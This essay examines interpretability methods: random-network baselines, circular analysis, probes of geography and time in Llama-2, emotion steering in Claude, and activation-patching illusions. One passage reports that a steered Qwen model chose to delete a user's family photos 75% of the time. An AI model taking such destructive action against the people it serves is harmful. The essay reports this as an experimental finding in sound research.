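What the researcher randomizes also matters. Randomizing everything tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomizing the rest tests whether training the later layers made a difference. But the network also learned the token vectors, so a concept already present in them still counts as learned.

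Training also changes how the activations are distributed. In some trained models, one direction carries nearly all the variance at certain layers, which could make a concept harder to read with a given ridge penalty and a few hundred examples. A random network might then score higher than the trained one for reasons unrelated to the concept. Choosing the penalty separately for each network would reduce this problem.

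Beating a random network is weak support for a strong claim, since a network could do so by learning only ordinary word associations. The paper also calls this a low bar and suggests other comparisons, including partly trained networks and networks with a single randomized block. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but that can't help with labeled projections. A rotation preserves all distances, so class-mean directions, LDA and ridge regression separate the classes exactly as well as before.

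The paper more broadly proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what the explanation should predict, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report the uncertainty and test the explanation against specific alternatives. This helps most when several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. A network with country features and a network with a real map could both give an R² of 0.9 on randomly chosen names, and testing another 10,000 such names would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require a different kind of test, such as leaving out a continent.

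### Rediscovering what was already known

A photograph of a male goldeneye duck throwing back its head can look like a skvader, the winged hare of Swedish folklore. Someone who didn't think of ducks could show statistically that the animal matches a skvader better than it matches a rabbit, a cat or a fox. More photographs would give the same result, because the duck always looks like a skvader in this pose.

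This is the leading example in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, where Mika Rubinov defines circular analysis of knowledge. The pattern is real and will replicate, unlike one that double dipping finds in noise. But existing knowledge already accounts for it, and the analysis misses this by comparing the new hypothesis with a weak alternative that leaves that knowledge out. Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

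Rubinov's remedy is to build existing knowledge into a benchmark model and generate many artificial datasets that match the benchmark but are otherwise as random as possible. Researchers then measure the proposed effect in each dataset. If the effect is no stronger in the real data than in the artificial data, it adds nothing to what was already known.

Comparing a probe with random guessing ignores the geographic information that word associations are known to carry. Researchers have recovered city locations from word statistics since at least 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark cite some of that work but set it aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word vectors on their own 39,585 places. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from a formula for word co-occurrence, and these reproduced the geometry of concept hierarchies.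 Such vectors are closer to the kind of benchmark Rubinov has in mind.

Word associations account for most of the map of the world in Llama-2's activations, but not all of it, at least when one allows only linear predictions. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that static word vectors could predict, and R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance at random barely changed R².

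The neuroscientist Linda Douw told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that restating old knowledge in new terms becomes a problem when researchers believe their findings should replace or revise what was known. The claim that Llama-2 activations predict latitude does no harm, but the claim that Llama-2 has a model of the world, and not just word statistics, needs the benchmark.

Agreement between methods can be redundant in the same way. Rubinov (2025) argues in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* that k-means, UMAP and a common method for finding communities in networks have equivalent underlying objectives. If that is right, finding the same clusters with k-means and UMAP is weaker confirmation than it appears.

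### Does the network use the direction?

A network can carry information that its later layers ignore, so steering can provide evidence that a held-out plot can't.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings. They first measured how strongly each emotion direction tracked the ratings. Then they added 35 of the directions, one at a time, to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Across all 35, the effect of adding a direction had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it had tracked the ratings beforehand. This is much better evidence than a single successful intervention, because measurements of the activations predicted the results of 35 different interventions.

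An intervention can also work when the label is wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark found what they call a time neuron in Llama-2-7B, whose activity correlates with the release dates of songs, films and books. Forcing it to different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous work, and nine other neurons had no comparable effect. But when they switched it off while the model read Wikipedia, the predictions that worsened most were mainly of words in titles and names, such as the name of a band's third album. Only two of the ten most affected were digits of a year. The neuron does affect the dates the model predicts, but it may have as much to do with popular music as with time.

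The pain direction raises the same question more sharply. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Qwen model a choice between a button that did nothing and one that deleted the user's family photos. The model chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% with random directions of the same size, and never without steering, so the effect depends on which direction is added. Yet the steered model did not try to make the supposed pain stop. When they asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one as both on 52% of prompts. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to avoid harm than like pain, and the researchers' own interpretation is similar.

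The direction also doesn't seem to have this effect in normal use. It became active when users insulted the model, but the model never deleted the photos in 560 choices during such conversations without steering. Removing the direction changed the responses to hostile conversations in only one of the 25 models.

A network may still use a component even if removing it doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing only one of them doesn't change the output, because the other copy remains. A researcher who tried one removal at a time would therefore conclude that the network uses neither. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network does use A.

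An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by succeeding through a part of the network that normally plays no role. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. The researcher can replace a whole layer's activations or only their component along one direction.

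Take a network whose input x is either 1 or −1, with three hidden entries and an output equal to the first entry plus twice the third:

hidden = (x, x, 0), output = h₁ + 2h₃ = x.

Only the first entry carries the input to the output. The second copies the input but doesn't affect the output, and the third would affect the output but is always zero. If we patch along the direction (0, 1, 1), which mixes the last two entries, with x = 1 and the replacement taken from x = −1, the hidden entries become (1, 0, −1) and the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The output flips exactly as if this direction carried the input, although the network never uses it that way. This happens because the direction combines the second entry's correlation with the input and the third entry's effect on the output.

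The same thing happens in GPT-2 small when it finishes a sentence such as "Lisa and Max went to the park, and Max gave a flower to". The answer depends partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. In one block of the network, replacing all the activations with those from a sentence in the opposite order slightly helped the model give the right name. A search for the most disruptive direction in that block found one that hurt the model's performance about three times as much as the full replacement had helped it. A block with random weights contained a direction that was even more disruptive.

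Whether to call this an illusion depends on what one considers the natural parts of a network. In the three-entry example, choosing different coordinates would make (0, 1, 1) one of the basic variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews later research showing that swapping activations between inputs distinguishes explanations better than deleting parts of the network does, but a high score for one explanation doesn't rule out an incompatible one. If the method can match the explanation to the network flexibly enough, the explanation can score well even on a network that doesn't work the way it describes.

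The risk is highest when researchers search for a direction that produces an effect. A class-mean direction carries less of this risk because it depends only on how the activations differ between classes. In the three-entry network, it would give the third entry no weight. In a real network, such entries may vary slightly, and a strong enough push can still drive them far outside their normal range. The results with the pain direction depended heavily on the strength of the push. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button was listed first. Researchers could check whether the network ever operates in that range by comparing the size of the push with how far ordinary text moves the activations along the same direction.
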